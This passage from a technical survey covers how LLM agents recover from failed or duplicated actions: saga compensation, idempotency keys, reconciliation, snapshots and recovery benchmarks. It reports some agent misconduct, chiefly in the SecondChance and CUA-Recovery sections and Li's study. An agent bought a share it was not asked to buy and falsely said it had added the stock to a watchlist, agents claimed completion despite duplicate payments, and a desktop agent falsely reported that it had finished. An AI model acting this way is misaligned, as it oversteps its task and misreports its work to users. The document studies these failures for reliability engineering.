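The RAC team compared its system with a plain agent built in LangGraph, the same agent with written instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. The team couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run, and SagaLLM's creators didn't reply, so the team repaired the code, following the SagaLLM paper as closely as they could. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated each problem three times. By default, a language model found RAC's compensation pairs.

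The team claims that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both latency and tokens on complex problems, while the conference abstract puts the improvement at 10 times or more. The results vary more widely than either figure suggests. On eight planning problems from REALM-Bench and the team's extension of it, SagaLLM took 2 to 43 times as long as RAC. It used up to 26 times as many tokens, but on one problem it used half as many.

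SagaLLM also uses a lot of tokens for a baseline. On the five original REALM-Bench problems, whose descriptions mention the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs. It used about 50,000 tokens per pass through the five problems, compared with about 73,000 for RAC. RAC therefore saves no tokens when a plain agent can already handle the failures.

The three problems the team added are more informative because their descriptions contain no warning about the failures. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

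| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, and it handled both kinds of machine failure every time. But the flight problem most resembles a saga, since the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC managed this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one, GPT-5.4. The paper attributes the worse results to hallucinations. Pairs declared by a person might have prevented the failures, but the paper doesn't report results for them on this problem. Three runs per problem are also too few to rely on, and the paper's tables give different results for RAC with Gemini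 on one of the original problems (three of three runs solved in one table, one of three in another).

On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that *POLAR* also used, RAC and SagaLLM both scored between 97% and 100% in all three domains. These scores count handing the customer over to a person as a success if the agent leaves no side effects. In the telecom domain, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM 2%. RAC took longer there, 58 seconds compared with 32, presumably because solving a customer's problem takes more work than handing it over.

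*POLAR* tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation registry on this benchmark. Compared with an agent that had no safety check, the adaptation raised the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In retail, the two strongest models lost about half their score. Neither study tested the original SagaLLM, so together they show mainly that results depend on how a team builds and scores such a system.

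### Undoing cloud operations

STRATUS applies compensation to an agent that repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR*, it divides the repair into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. After each transaction, it keeps or reverses the changes based on a severity score for the fault, under a rule named Transactional Non-Regression.

Suppose a website is returning errors, and the repair agent raises the memory limit of one service and restarts another. If the error rate rises, the undo agent takes the latest action off the stack and reverses it, then does the same with the one before. The repair agent can then try something else from the original state. This lets it experiment, because a failed attempt should leave the service no worse than before.

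This approach suits cloud operations because most of the state belongs to the operator, and a setting usually has an old value to go back to. A restart, however, erases whatever the service held in memory, and restarting again does not recover it. The severity score covers only what the operator measures, so if an agent stops the errors by deleting a queue of unprocessed orders, the error rate falls and the system keeps the change. A builder should combine the score with limits on what the repair agent may delete.

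### When the compensation fails

A compensating action is a call to a service, so it can fail like any other call. Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to complete once it has begun, because aborting it would make no sense. A database system can retry it until it succeeds. Retrying may not be enough when an agent cancels a hotel booking, because the cancellation page may be down all night and the free cancellation period may have ended by morning.

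Garcia-Molina and Salem considered a compensation that contains an error and fails each time it runs. The saga is then stuck, since the system can neither finish it nor cancel it. They suggested that a programmer could supply a second version that reaches the same result by a different method, or a person could correct the fault and let the system continue. They thought that waiting for a person did little harm, because a stuck saga holds no locks and other users can carry on. For an agent's bookings, waiting can be expensive because cancellation deadlines may pass.

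When a compensation fails, RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback and returns an error, which RAC logs and sends to the user. If the hotel's cancellation failed, RAC would not cancel the flight, and the $420 refund could lapse. A better rollback would continue with every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one, then hand the rest to a person, along with the confirmation number, the amount at stake and the deadline.

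Compensations can also stop working between the booking and the cancellation. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that rolling back an ordinary transaction requires only the database's log, but rolling back a saga also requires the compensating program. They recommend storing that program in the database before the step commits. An agent's runtime usually depends on someone else's program. The tool's maker might rename `cancel_flight`, or the operator's access token might expire. Before booking, the runtime should check that the cancellation tool exists and that its own credentials will last until the cancellation deadline.

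### Compensations that cause harm

A compensation acts on the current state of the world, which may have changed since the agent took the original step. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer returning goods. The sale may have triggered an order to the supplier, and whether to cancel that order too depends on whether other customers want the goods. In an airline system, a cancelled seat may go to somebody on the waiting list, so an agent that cancels a booking by mistake may be unable to rebook the flight.

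The runtime should look up the current state before it runs a compensating action. If a traveller has already checked in at a hotel, cancelling the booking would leave them without a room. A person should decide in such cases.

Unnecessary compensations also cause harm. In a simulation with permanent machine failures and no limit on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real bookings, every round could involve a fee, so an agent that booked and cancelled the $300 room five times would lose $225. The hotel might also block the account. A builder can prevent this by limiting the number of compensations per task and requiring a person's approval before the agent repeats a step it has already compensated.

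A compensating message also affects the people who receive it. If an agent sends a wrong notice to 2,000 customers, a correction is usually worth sending, but if only three of them opened the notice, correcting all 2,000 may confuse more people than it helps.

### When going forward is better

Backward recovery also reverses steps that were correct. If an agent is sending 500 invoices and the 320th fails because the customer's address is missing, strict backward recovery would send cancellation notices to 319 customers who had received correct invoices. The agent should instead skip the faulty invoice, send the rest and report the failure. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about a bank that pays interest on all its accounts, where a failure in one account needn't affect the others.

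In the trip example, cancelling loses $45 and leaves the traveller without a trip. If another car company charges $30 more, booking with them costs less than cancelling and completes the task. If no car is available, the traveller may accept a train. Continuing the trip makes sense if the traveller accepts the result and the extra cost is less than the residue plus the value of the trip. The runtime can calculate the residue, but only the traveller knows what the trip is worth, so the runtime should ask if time allows.

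A partial rollback can be better than either. With a save-point after the flight booking, the agent could keep the $420 flight, cancel the hotel at a loss of $45, and book another hotel with a shuttle from the airport.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's forward recovery, the system already has the code for the missing steps and only has to run it. An agent has no such code, so the model has to choose the remaining steps again. A log of what has happened makes a good choice more likely, and RAC's summaries serve this purpose. The agent should also get the cancellation deadlines, because the flight could stop being refundable during a long search for another car.

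### Reporting the residue

After a rollback, the user has to know which effects remain. An agent that reports only "the trip has been cancelled" leaves out the $45 and any cancellation that failed.

TaskVM, a prototype built by Yang and colleagues, shows a dialog before a rollback starts. The dialog lists the completed steps that the system would restore or replay and marks the effects that it can't compensate for automatically. Each locked item has a badge that explains why it is irreversible. The system builds this list only from its record of the actions it has carried out, so the agent's description of its work can't alter the list.

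In the study with 37 participants, 11 rolled something back with TaskVM, 17 times in all, compared with two participants and four rollbacks with the chat interface. Thirteen of the TaskVM rollbacks took place outside the two tasks that asked for an undo. A few participants also answered questions about what the agent had done and rated their confidence. Average confidence was 71% with the chat interface and 70% with TaskVM, while 45% and 57% of the answer sets, respectively, were fully correct. There were only about 20 answer sets per interface, so the difference may be due to chance, but people were overconfident with both.

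A badge that marks an action as irreversible doesn't indicate what the user should do about it. A useful report also gives the amount, the deadline and the person who has to act. If the hotel's cancellation page had been down in the trip example, the report might look like this:

| Step | Result of the rollback | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Cancelled, and the airline has confirmed it | $420 refund due; check the card statement |
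| Hotel | Cancellation failed after three attempts | Call the hotel before 18:00 with the confirmation number to get $255 back; after that, the full $300 is lost |
| Car | The booking failed, and the company has no record of it | Nothing |
| E-mail | The runtime deleted it before sending | Nothing |

The runtime should confirm each result with the service before it fills in such a table. Yang and colleagues use a separate verifier program that checks fresh screenshots without access to the agent's reasoning. The same check works for cancellations. A reply that the hotel has "received" a request doesn't prove that it has released the room, so the runtime should look up the booking again and report it as open until the hotel shows it as cancelled.

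## Retrying when nobody knows whether the action happened

An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. Suppose an agent asks a hotel's booking service to reserve a room and charge $300. The service does both, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, and the runtime reports a timeout. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. If the request had been lost on its way to the hotel, the agent would have seen the same timeout. The agent may therefore pay $600 for two rooms if it tries again, or leave the traveller without a room if it doesn't.

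Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $300. In 0.5% of cases the request never reaches the service, and in another 0.5% the payment goes through but the reply gets lost. The runtime sees about ten timeouts and can't tell which payments were made. Retrying every timeout would make about five duplicate payments, worth $1,500, while never retrying would leave about five payments unmade. A short trial may not reveal the problem, because 100 payments have only a 39% chance of including a lost reply.

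An at-least-once policy retries a step until it is confirmed, while an at-most-once policy does not retry it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends at-least-once for steps that are safe to repeat, and at-most-once for charging a card or sending a single text message. At-most-once prevents duplicates, but someone still has to find the payments that never went through.

Repeating an idempotent action, such as marking an invoice as paid, does no harm. A builder can make the operator's own tools idempotent, for example with a database rule that allows only one booking per trip number. For other companies' services, the usual solution is an idempotency key, if the service accepts one.

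### How idempotency keys work

Stripe, a payment company, documents its keys in detail. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a payment works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the client (here, the agent's runtime) creates a key, such as a long random string, and saves it.
2. The client sends the key with the payment request.
3. Stripe starts the payment and saves its reply under that key, even if the reply is an error.
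4. If the client receives nothing, it sends the same request with the same key. Stripe returns the saved reply without charging the card again.
5. If the first request is still running, Stripe returns a conflict error. The client waits and tries again with the same key.
6. If the amount or any other detail has changed, Stripe returns an error and doesn't make the second payment.

If the hotel's booking service followed these rules, the agent could retry after the timeout. It would get the original confirmation if the first request had gone through, and a new booking if it hadn't.

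Step 6 matters when the agent changes its request. If the room now costs $310, the agent may try to pay that amount instead, even though the first payment of $300 may have gone through. Stripe advises clients to use a new key for a corrected payment only after they have confirmed that the original payment failed and isn't still running.

Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. After that, a retry with the old key can make a second payment, so clients should stop retrying 24 hours after the first attempt. The newer version of Stripe's interface has a 30-day window. Chargebee, a billing company, keeps keys for only 30 minutes. If an agent's payment times out in the evening and a person approves the retry the next morning, the key will still work at Stripe but not at Chargebee. The runtime should therefore store each key's expiry time with the key.

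Retrying with the same idempotency key doesn't always show whether the action happened. In the older version of Stripe's API, if the first attempt ended in an internal server error, every retry with the same key returns that error, whether or not the payment went through. The client then has to look up the payment in Stripe's records. Stripe recommends including the client's own reference in every request, so that the client can match a payment it finds later to its order.

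### Who should create the key

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate only if every attempt uses the same key. A language model writes each tool call from scratch, so it may generate a new key when it retries. A payment service would then treat the retry as a new payment.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied retries in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services in which calls fail in controlled ways and a log records what the services actually did. In one experiment, every service accepted idempotency keys, and some requests were still on their way when the agent tried again. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the model had made a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Two cases are few, but there is little doubt about the result, because a service treats a request with a new key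 as a new request. More often, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key. This happened 56 times, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates.

The runtime should therefore create the keys. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises builders to calculate the key from the operation's inputs, so that every retry produces the same one. But if the model writes "Hotel Bristol" the first time and "Bristol Hotel" the second, the two attempts get different keys. Conversely, if two colleagues need identical rooms, both bookings get the same key, and the service returns the first confirmation again instead of making a second booking.

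Including the time when calculating a key creates another weakness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds the key from the agent's name, the action, its contents and the period in which the call falls. If each period lasts an hour, attempts at 10:59 and 11:01 get different keys.

Giving each intended action its own random key, and saving that key before the first attempt, is safer. The runtime then has to decide whether a later call is a retry or a new action. While the outcome of a booking is unknown, the runtime should treat any call for the same traveller and dates as a retry and attach the saved key, replacing any key the model supplies. If other details of the call have changed, the service returns a mismatch error, and the runtime has to find out what happened to the first attempt.

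Stripe's libraries can create idempotency keys for their own automatic retries, but if the agent calls the payment tool again, the library treats that call as a separate payment. Stripe tells developers to save a key themselves if retries can span several calls or a restart.

### When the service doesn't accept keys

Without a key, the runtime has to find out what happened before it tries again. This is called reconciliation, and it takes four steps:

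1. Record. Before the call, the runtime saves what it is about to do, with a reference of its own, and includes that reference in the request if the service has a field for it.
2. Query. After a timeout or an unclear error, the runtime asks the service for the booking with that reference.
3. Match. The runtime compares every detail that matters, such as the hotel, the dates, the guest and the amount.
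4. Decide. If the booking exists, the runtime records it as made. If the service has confirmed that it doesn't exist and can't still appear, the runtime tries again. Otherwise it keeps checking or asks a person.

Expedia Group explains that a gateway timeout in its booking interface for travel companies may come from a fault before or after the booking was created, so the type of error doesn't show whether the booking exists. A company whose request fails can look up the booking with its own reference and the e-mail address it used. According to Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, most bookings are settled within 13 to 30 seconds, but some take up to 90. The company can check three times in the first 90 seconds and continue for 30 minutes before it contacts Expedia.

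Without a reference, it is harder to match a booking to the call that made it. If the agent's company books ten rooms a day at the same hotel, a $300 charge from this morning may belong to another traveller. The runtime can save the list of existing bookings before the call and look for a new one afterwards, but another agent may have made that one. Letting only one agent at a time book at that hotel removes the ambiguity, but other agents may have to wait.

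The third step has to cover all the details because a service may carry out only part of a request. If the hotel created the booking but failed to take the payment, a check that looked only for a booking would wrongly report success.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around tool calls that checks whether an action took effect. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper repeats the call only after "false". They tested it in 300 simulated runs with one small model, using the wrapper in half of them. It reduced duplicates, while task success stayed about the same. They acknowledge that without idempotency keys, there is still a small window in which duplicates can occur.

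If the outcome is still unknown when time runs out, the choice depends on which error would do less harm. If there is an even chance that the hotel booking exists, trying again risks a second room that costs $45 to cancel, an expected loss of $22.50. Not trying again risks leaving the traveller without a room. A second booking is reasonable here, provided that the runtime watches for the first one and cancels it if it appears. Retrying a bank transfer to a supplier is harder to justify, because a duplicate might lose the whole amount and the payment can usually wait until someone has called the bank.

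### Requests that are still on their way

A service may also receive a request late. Suppose a request to book a hotel room sits in a queue for 90 seconds. The agent checks after 20 seconds, finds no booking and sends a second request. The hotel then carries out both requests.

Li tested nine recent models on both kinds of timeout. When the action had already happened and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the request took 90 seconds to arrive, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs.

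Li also proves that checking can't solve this by itself. A request may be lost, or it may arrive after the agent has finished checking, and every check returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must send it again, so it will also send it again when the request is only delayed, causing a duplicate.

Waiting helps only if the agent knows how late a request can arrive. With the fixed 90-second delay, a runtime that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per task. When every service accepted keys and the runtime attached them, 94% of runs were right and a task took 1.5 minutes. Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages would differ elsewhere. But without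 a guaranteed upper limit on the delay, a request could arrive after any wait.

A check that returns outdated information can be worse than no check. After faults in which the service had carried out all or part of the action, or would do so later, the strongest models duplicated 28% of actions when the service's lists were up to date and 31% when they lagged. When the models had no way to check, they duplicated 13%, because they asked the simulated human operator for help in 87% of runs. That operator always answered correctly, which real operators can't guarantee.

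Safety software can have a similar effect. Li tested a layer that told the model it would check before repeating any call. With it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of the late-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The layer should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that a check can settle it.

Many client libraries retry failed calls automatically, before the model sees any error. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Builders should switch off automatic retries for calls that change something, unless the calls carry a key. Users also can't rely on the agent to report duplicate actions. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

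### UndoBench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how often agents recover from such faults in tasks they can otherwise complete. They ran every task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. If *C* is 1 when the normal run succeeds and *F* is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the recovery rate is

Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*C*,

where the sums run over all pairs. Suppose that 80 of 100 normal runs succeed, and that 40 of those 80 also succeed with the fault. The recovery rate is 50%. Failures on tasks the agent could never do don't lower it.

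They distinguish five moments at which a fault can strike:

| Moment | In the hotel example | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The request never reaches the hotel | In a later experiment |
| During the change | The hotel reserves the room but doesn't finish the payment | In a later experiment, on four tasks |
| After the change, before the reply | The hotel charges $300 and the reply gets lost | In the main study |
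| After the reply, before the agent saves its progress | The runtime crashes just after receiving the confirmation | No |
| During a compensation | The cancellation breaks off halfway | No |

The main study compared three methods on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and changing a database's structure. The first method retried every failed call up to three times. The second did the same but attached a key to each call that changed something. The third kept a local journal but couldn't query the services. With two models, two agent frameworks and 20 repetitions, the study had 2,880 pairs, or 5,760 runs.

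Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they could do normally, they completed 46.7% when the reply got lost.

| Method | Recovery rate | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Local journal | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys reduced duplicates only a little because few services used them. On the three endpoints (addresses that accept a particular request) that honoured keys, agents recovered without duplicates in 100% of cases. With naive retry, they did so in 40% of cases for subscription renewals, 65% for wire transfers and 100% for notifications. Another three tasks resisted duplicates without keys, for example because the database refused to make the same change twice. The other six had no protection, and five of them had duplicates in every run. With only 12 tasks, the overall advantage of keys over naive retry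 was not statistically significant.

The two models in the main study, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small by current standards, so Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These newer models completed 79.2% of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered in 21.5% of the tasks they could do and caused duplicates in 58.4% of runs. Keys raised the recovery rate to 33.2%. The high duplicate rate seems to conflict with Li's finding that strong models rarely cause duplicates after a lost reply, probably because UndoBench's naive method repeats the failed call automatically, which leaves the model little chance to check first.

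They then added support for keys to all 12 tasks. With the same two newer models, the recovery rate rose to 97.2%, and none of the 960 faulted runs had a duplicate. The 21 remaining failures came from invalid model responses, 17 of them before the agent had made any tool call. This is the clearest evidence that the services' lack of support caused the poor results in the main comparison, though operators can rarely add that support themselves.

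The later experiment on the moment of the fault used the newer models and four tasks with several steps. It also included a method that checks before retrying. The table gives recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

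If the failure comes before the change, all the methods work about equally well, because there is nothing yet for a retry to duplicate. If it comes during the change, idempotency keys don't help, because each key covers one call and the damage is a half-finished sequence. Checking helped with only one of the four tasks, moving a website's traffic to a new version. In another, Git had left a lock file behind, and the agent couldn't continue until somebody removed it. Checking can reveal a half-finished change, but the agent also needs a way to repair it.

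The main study's fault always occurred after the change had succeeded, so never retrying would have been the right choice every time. This helped the method that checks before retrying. In a separate test on all 12 tasks, that method couldn't check the result in seven and didn't retry, which counted as full recovery. In real use, some of those requests would never have arrived, and the payments would still be owed. An operator comparing recovery methods should mix timeouts where the action happened with timeouts where it didn't in one test, as Li did.

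### After restoring a snapshot

A restore can also erase a confirmation the agent has already received, as with the paid invoice that then looks unpaid. *Always-On Agents* adds that a restored agent often words its request slightly differently, so the service may treat the repeated payment as a new one. The restore also erases a key stored only on the restored machine.

Restoring a snapshot can bring back permissions in the same way. Suppose a manager approved one payment and the agent used the approval. If the operator then restored a snapshot in which the approval was still unused, the agent could use it for a second payment unless the runtime checked for earlier use. A restore can also bring back access that the operator has since revoked.

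The remedy for both is a record of irreversible effects that the operator keeps outside the snapshot. Before each call, the runtime writes the intended action and its key there, and afterwards it adds the result. When a restored agent requests a payment, the runtime first checks the record for it. If the payment succeeded, the runtime returns the stored result without contacting the service. If the record contains an attempt but no result, the runtime treats it as a lost acknowledgement and reconciles it. The runtime must write the entry before the call, because a crash between the payment and a later entry would leave no sign that the agent had paid.

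According to LangChain's *Durable Execution*, developers using LangGraph can wrap calls with side effects in "tasks", and a resumed workflow then reads their results from storage without running them again. If the program stopped before storing a result, the resumed workflow has nothing to read, and LangChain also tells developers to make workflows safe to repeat.

The record should also hold the current state of every permission, so that after restoring a checkpoint the runtime can remove any permission that has expired, been used or been revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, keeps its records of outside effects when it restores a checkpoint. When it starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it rechecks permissions and drops those that are no longer valid.

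After a restore, the agent may choose a different hotel for the same trip, and neither the key nor the exact details will match the first booking. So the runtime should also search the record by trip and traveller. If it finds the earlier booking, it should show that booking to the agent or a person before allowing another.

The record needs its own database, because restoring a shared database to an earlier time would erase the record's newest entries. The agent's account should not have permission to change the record. If the operator loses the record, it should rebuild the missing entries from the providers' lists of payments and bookings before the agent resumes work.

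## Testing whether recovery works

Recovery code runs rarely, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until an operator needs to recover something. PocketOS had already lost its live database when it learned that its newest visible backup was three months old. An operator can find such faults earlier by deliberately causing failures in a test environment and checking the state of the system after recovery.

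### What to measure

Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer twice for a $60 order and then discovers the mistake. A tester has to check five things separately:

- Repair: did the customer get the extra $60 back?
- Other harm: did the repair damage anything else, for example by refunding both charges?
- Completion: did the shop send the order?
- Disclosure: did the agent tell the customer about the mistake, and was its account true?
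- Residue: what remains? It might be three lines on a card statement, or an overdraft fee that the shop never hears about.

A test should check both that the agent completed the task and that it repaired the mistake. Otherwise, an agent could pass by sending the order but keeping the extra $60, or by refunding the $60 but forgetting to send the order. The evidence should come from the payment company's and the warehouse's records, because the agent's own report is part of what is being tested.

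### How SecondChance works

Dokme and colleagues scored most of these points separately in *SecondChance*. To collect errors that agents make on their own, rather than faults injected by researchers, they had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks, which produced 4,568 usable runs. A program compared the changes in each run with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors. The researchers chose 129 of these by fixed rules, without looking at how any model later recovered.

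Of these errors, 38 come from τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated telecom or banking customer. Another 37 come from BFCL, a set of scripted requests that require tool calls, and 54 from AppWorld. Each model resumed just after the mistake, with the history up to that point and one of four levels of help:

| Level of help | What the model learns about the error |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
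| Notice | An earlier action was a mistake |
| Location | Also which action it was |
| Repair guidance | Also what the action changed, a tested way to undo it if one exists, and when to involve the user |

The ten open-weight models were tested on all 129 errors. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, were tested only on the 75 errors outside AppWorld. Each pairing of model and error was run at four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs.

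A run counted as a full recovery if the error was gone at the end, nothing protected had changed and the task was complete. In runs with a simulated customer, the agent also had to follow the company's policy, meet the customer's goal, make no false claims and admit the error, before or after correcting it.

Before testing any model, the researchers checked which errors could be fixed. They carried out fixes for 57 errors and proved from the environment's code that 15 others had no fix.

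Some errors become unfixable the moment they happen. In one BFCL run, the user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The simulated broker can cancel an order but not delete it, so no later action could return the order book to its earlier state. Most customers would probably accept a cancelled order, as long as the purchase hadn't gone through. A test that requires an exact return to the earlier state would count even a successful compensation as a failure if it left a harmless trace, so testers should decide beforehand which traces they will accept. Of 30 BFCL runs that the researchers examined state by state, nine became unfixable at the mistaken action itself, and 14 were still fixable at the end.

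### Which models recovered

The table gives results for six of the models and the total for all 12.

| Model | Errors faced | Corrected, unaided | Fully recovered, unaided | Corrected, with guidance | Fully recovered, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 75 | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 128 | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128 | 2% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
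| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 1% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 129 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All 12 models | 1,437 runs per level | 2% | 2% | 11% | 5% |

A notice or the location alone made little difference in any of the three environments, though GPT-6.1-sol was a partial exception. Its rate of full recovery on the τ²-bench errors rose with each level of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and then 34%.

The recovery rate depends heavily on which errors are counted. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol made 20 full recoveries, which is 27% of the 75 errors it faced but 54% of the 37 that had a known fix. The 27% figure is more useful to an operator estimating how much damage will remain, and the 54% figure is more useful for comparing models. Of all 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were never corrected by any model.

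Many agents corrected an error without finishing the task, or finished the task without correcting the error. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but left the customer's goal unmet all ten times. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 14 to 18 of the 38 tasks at every level of help, but corrected none of the errors without guidance.

Without guidance, only GPT-6.1-sol regularly admitted its mistakes. Among the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, it told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. Guidance made several models more likely to admit errors, but not always more useful. For example, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its guided runs but corrected none of the errors. This could be worse than saying nothing, because a customer who hears about a mistake may reasonably assume that somebody is fixing it. The same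 model also kept changing the affected phone line or account in about a quarter of its runs.

Deletions were especially hard to repair. In AppWorld, guided models restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 runs, although a fix existed for each. They removed an unwanted record in 11 of 40 runs. This is another reason for the runtime to save a copy before an agent deletes anything.

In 18 of the 168 guided runs where a model corrected the error, it later undid the correction. A test that stops at the first correction would miss these reversals.

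Dokme and colleagues also counted the model calls per full recovery, including calls in failed attempts. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per recovery and Llama-3.3-70B, which rarely succeeded, used 415. A model with a low price per call can therefore be an expensive way to repair errors.

### What the sample leaves out

These results don't show how often agents make errors, because the researchers chose the 129 to balance error types and model sizes. An agent that errs once in 10,000 tasks and recovers 16% of the time may be safer than one that errs once in 100 and recovers half the time.

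The errors are also simpler than many real ones. Errors with a known fix typically involve a single field or effect, and all the errors from τ²-bench come from 14 telecom tasks. The screening program could find only errors that changed stored data, so it missed an agent that quoted a wrong price. Open-weight models made all the errors, so the sample may not include the kinds of mistake that the strongest models make.

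Each model faced each error once at each level of help, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models may be due to chance. A language model judged what the agents told customers. Two of the researchers checked ten conversations and agreed with it on all 60 answers. That is encouraging, but ten conversations are too few to validate its judgments across thousands of runs.

### Repair by the model or by the runtime

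In a separate experiment, Dokme and colleagues compared models that had to repair an error themselves with models that resumed after the test program had repaired it. They tested ten open-weight models on 18 BFCL errors whose exact repair was known, for 180 runs per condition.

| Who makes the repair | Error corrected at the end | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model, without help | 4 | 3 |
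| The model, with repair guidance | 48 | 27 |
| The model, with the exact calls to make | 74 | 33 |
| The test program, before the model resumes | 163 | 83 |
| No error to repair (clean start) | – | 64 |

Even when given the exact calls, the models corrected the error in only 41% of runs. When the program made the calls, the models completed three times as many tasks as they did with guidance. They also did at least as well with the program's help as they did from a clean start, though the difference between 83 and 64 may be due to chance. In 20 runs, the model undid the program's repair at least once, so a runtime should check the state again when the task ends.

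Unlike a real runtime, the test program had information about which action was wrong. In real use, a person, an automatic check or a model has to find the wrong action before the runtime can run the reversal from its log. Stronger models also need less help. In another set of runs on 19 BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with guidance corrected the error in 42 of 57 runs but completed only 21 runs.

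Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found a similar difference when they reversed changes to an agent's instructions. Their platform rewrites an agent's prompt after failures, and some rewrites make the agent worse. Restoring a stored copy of the old prompt returned the agent's results on test tasks to normal. When a model had to write the reversal without the old copy, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points below normal. The experiment covered only three such reversals. While in use, the new prompts also changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary variation, and restoring the old prompt doesn't repair the results customers received in the meantime.

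### Agents that use a desktop

Agents that click and type in ordinary applications get less information about what they have changed. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and built on that mistake for 40 steps. The error became apparent only when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

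To test recovery, researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents and restored the desktop to its state at up to six points in each run, from immediately after the mistake to 25 steps later. This produced 2,250 starting states. Each agent resumed its own failed runs without a warning and had up to 100 more steps and three attempts.

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any starting point, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, counting a task as completed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Runs in which the agent noticed its error succeeded only slightly more often than the others, 15.6% of the time compared with 12.2%, averaged over the six agents. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44.0% of its errors when it resumed five steps after the mistake, but completed none of those tasks.

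The scores can't be used to rank the agents, because each was tested on different states, all from tasks it had already failed. Still, success at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of whether an agent noticed its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors.

The median delay before an error became visible was 17 steps, which matters for deciding how long to keep snapshots. In 60% of the cases where the error showed up during the run, it did so only at the last step. A test in which the agent sees an error message right after the mistake is therefore much easier than real use.

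Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which raised the share of errors it detected from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. The recovery-trained model still fully succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts to recover from its own failures.

In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues tested whether agents can restore a desktop to an earlier state. Screenshots are a poor test of this, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. The researchers took a successful run, made wrong moves partway through and had the agent return to the state before those moves. Then they replayed the rest of the original run. They counted the recovery as successful if the task still succeeded and the screen matched.

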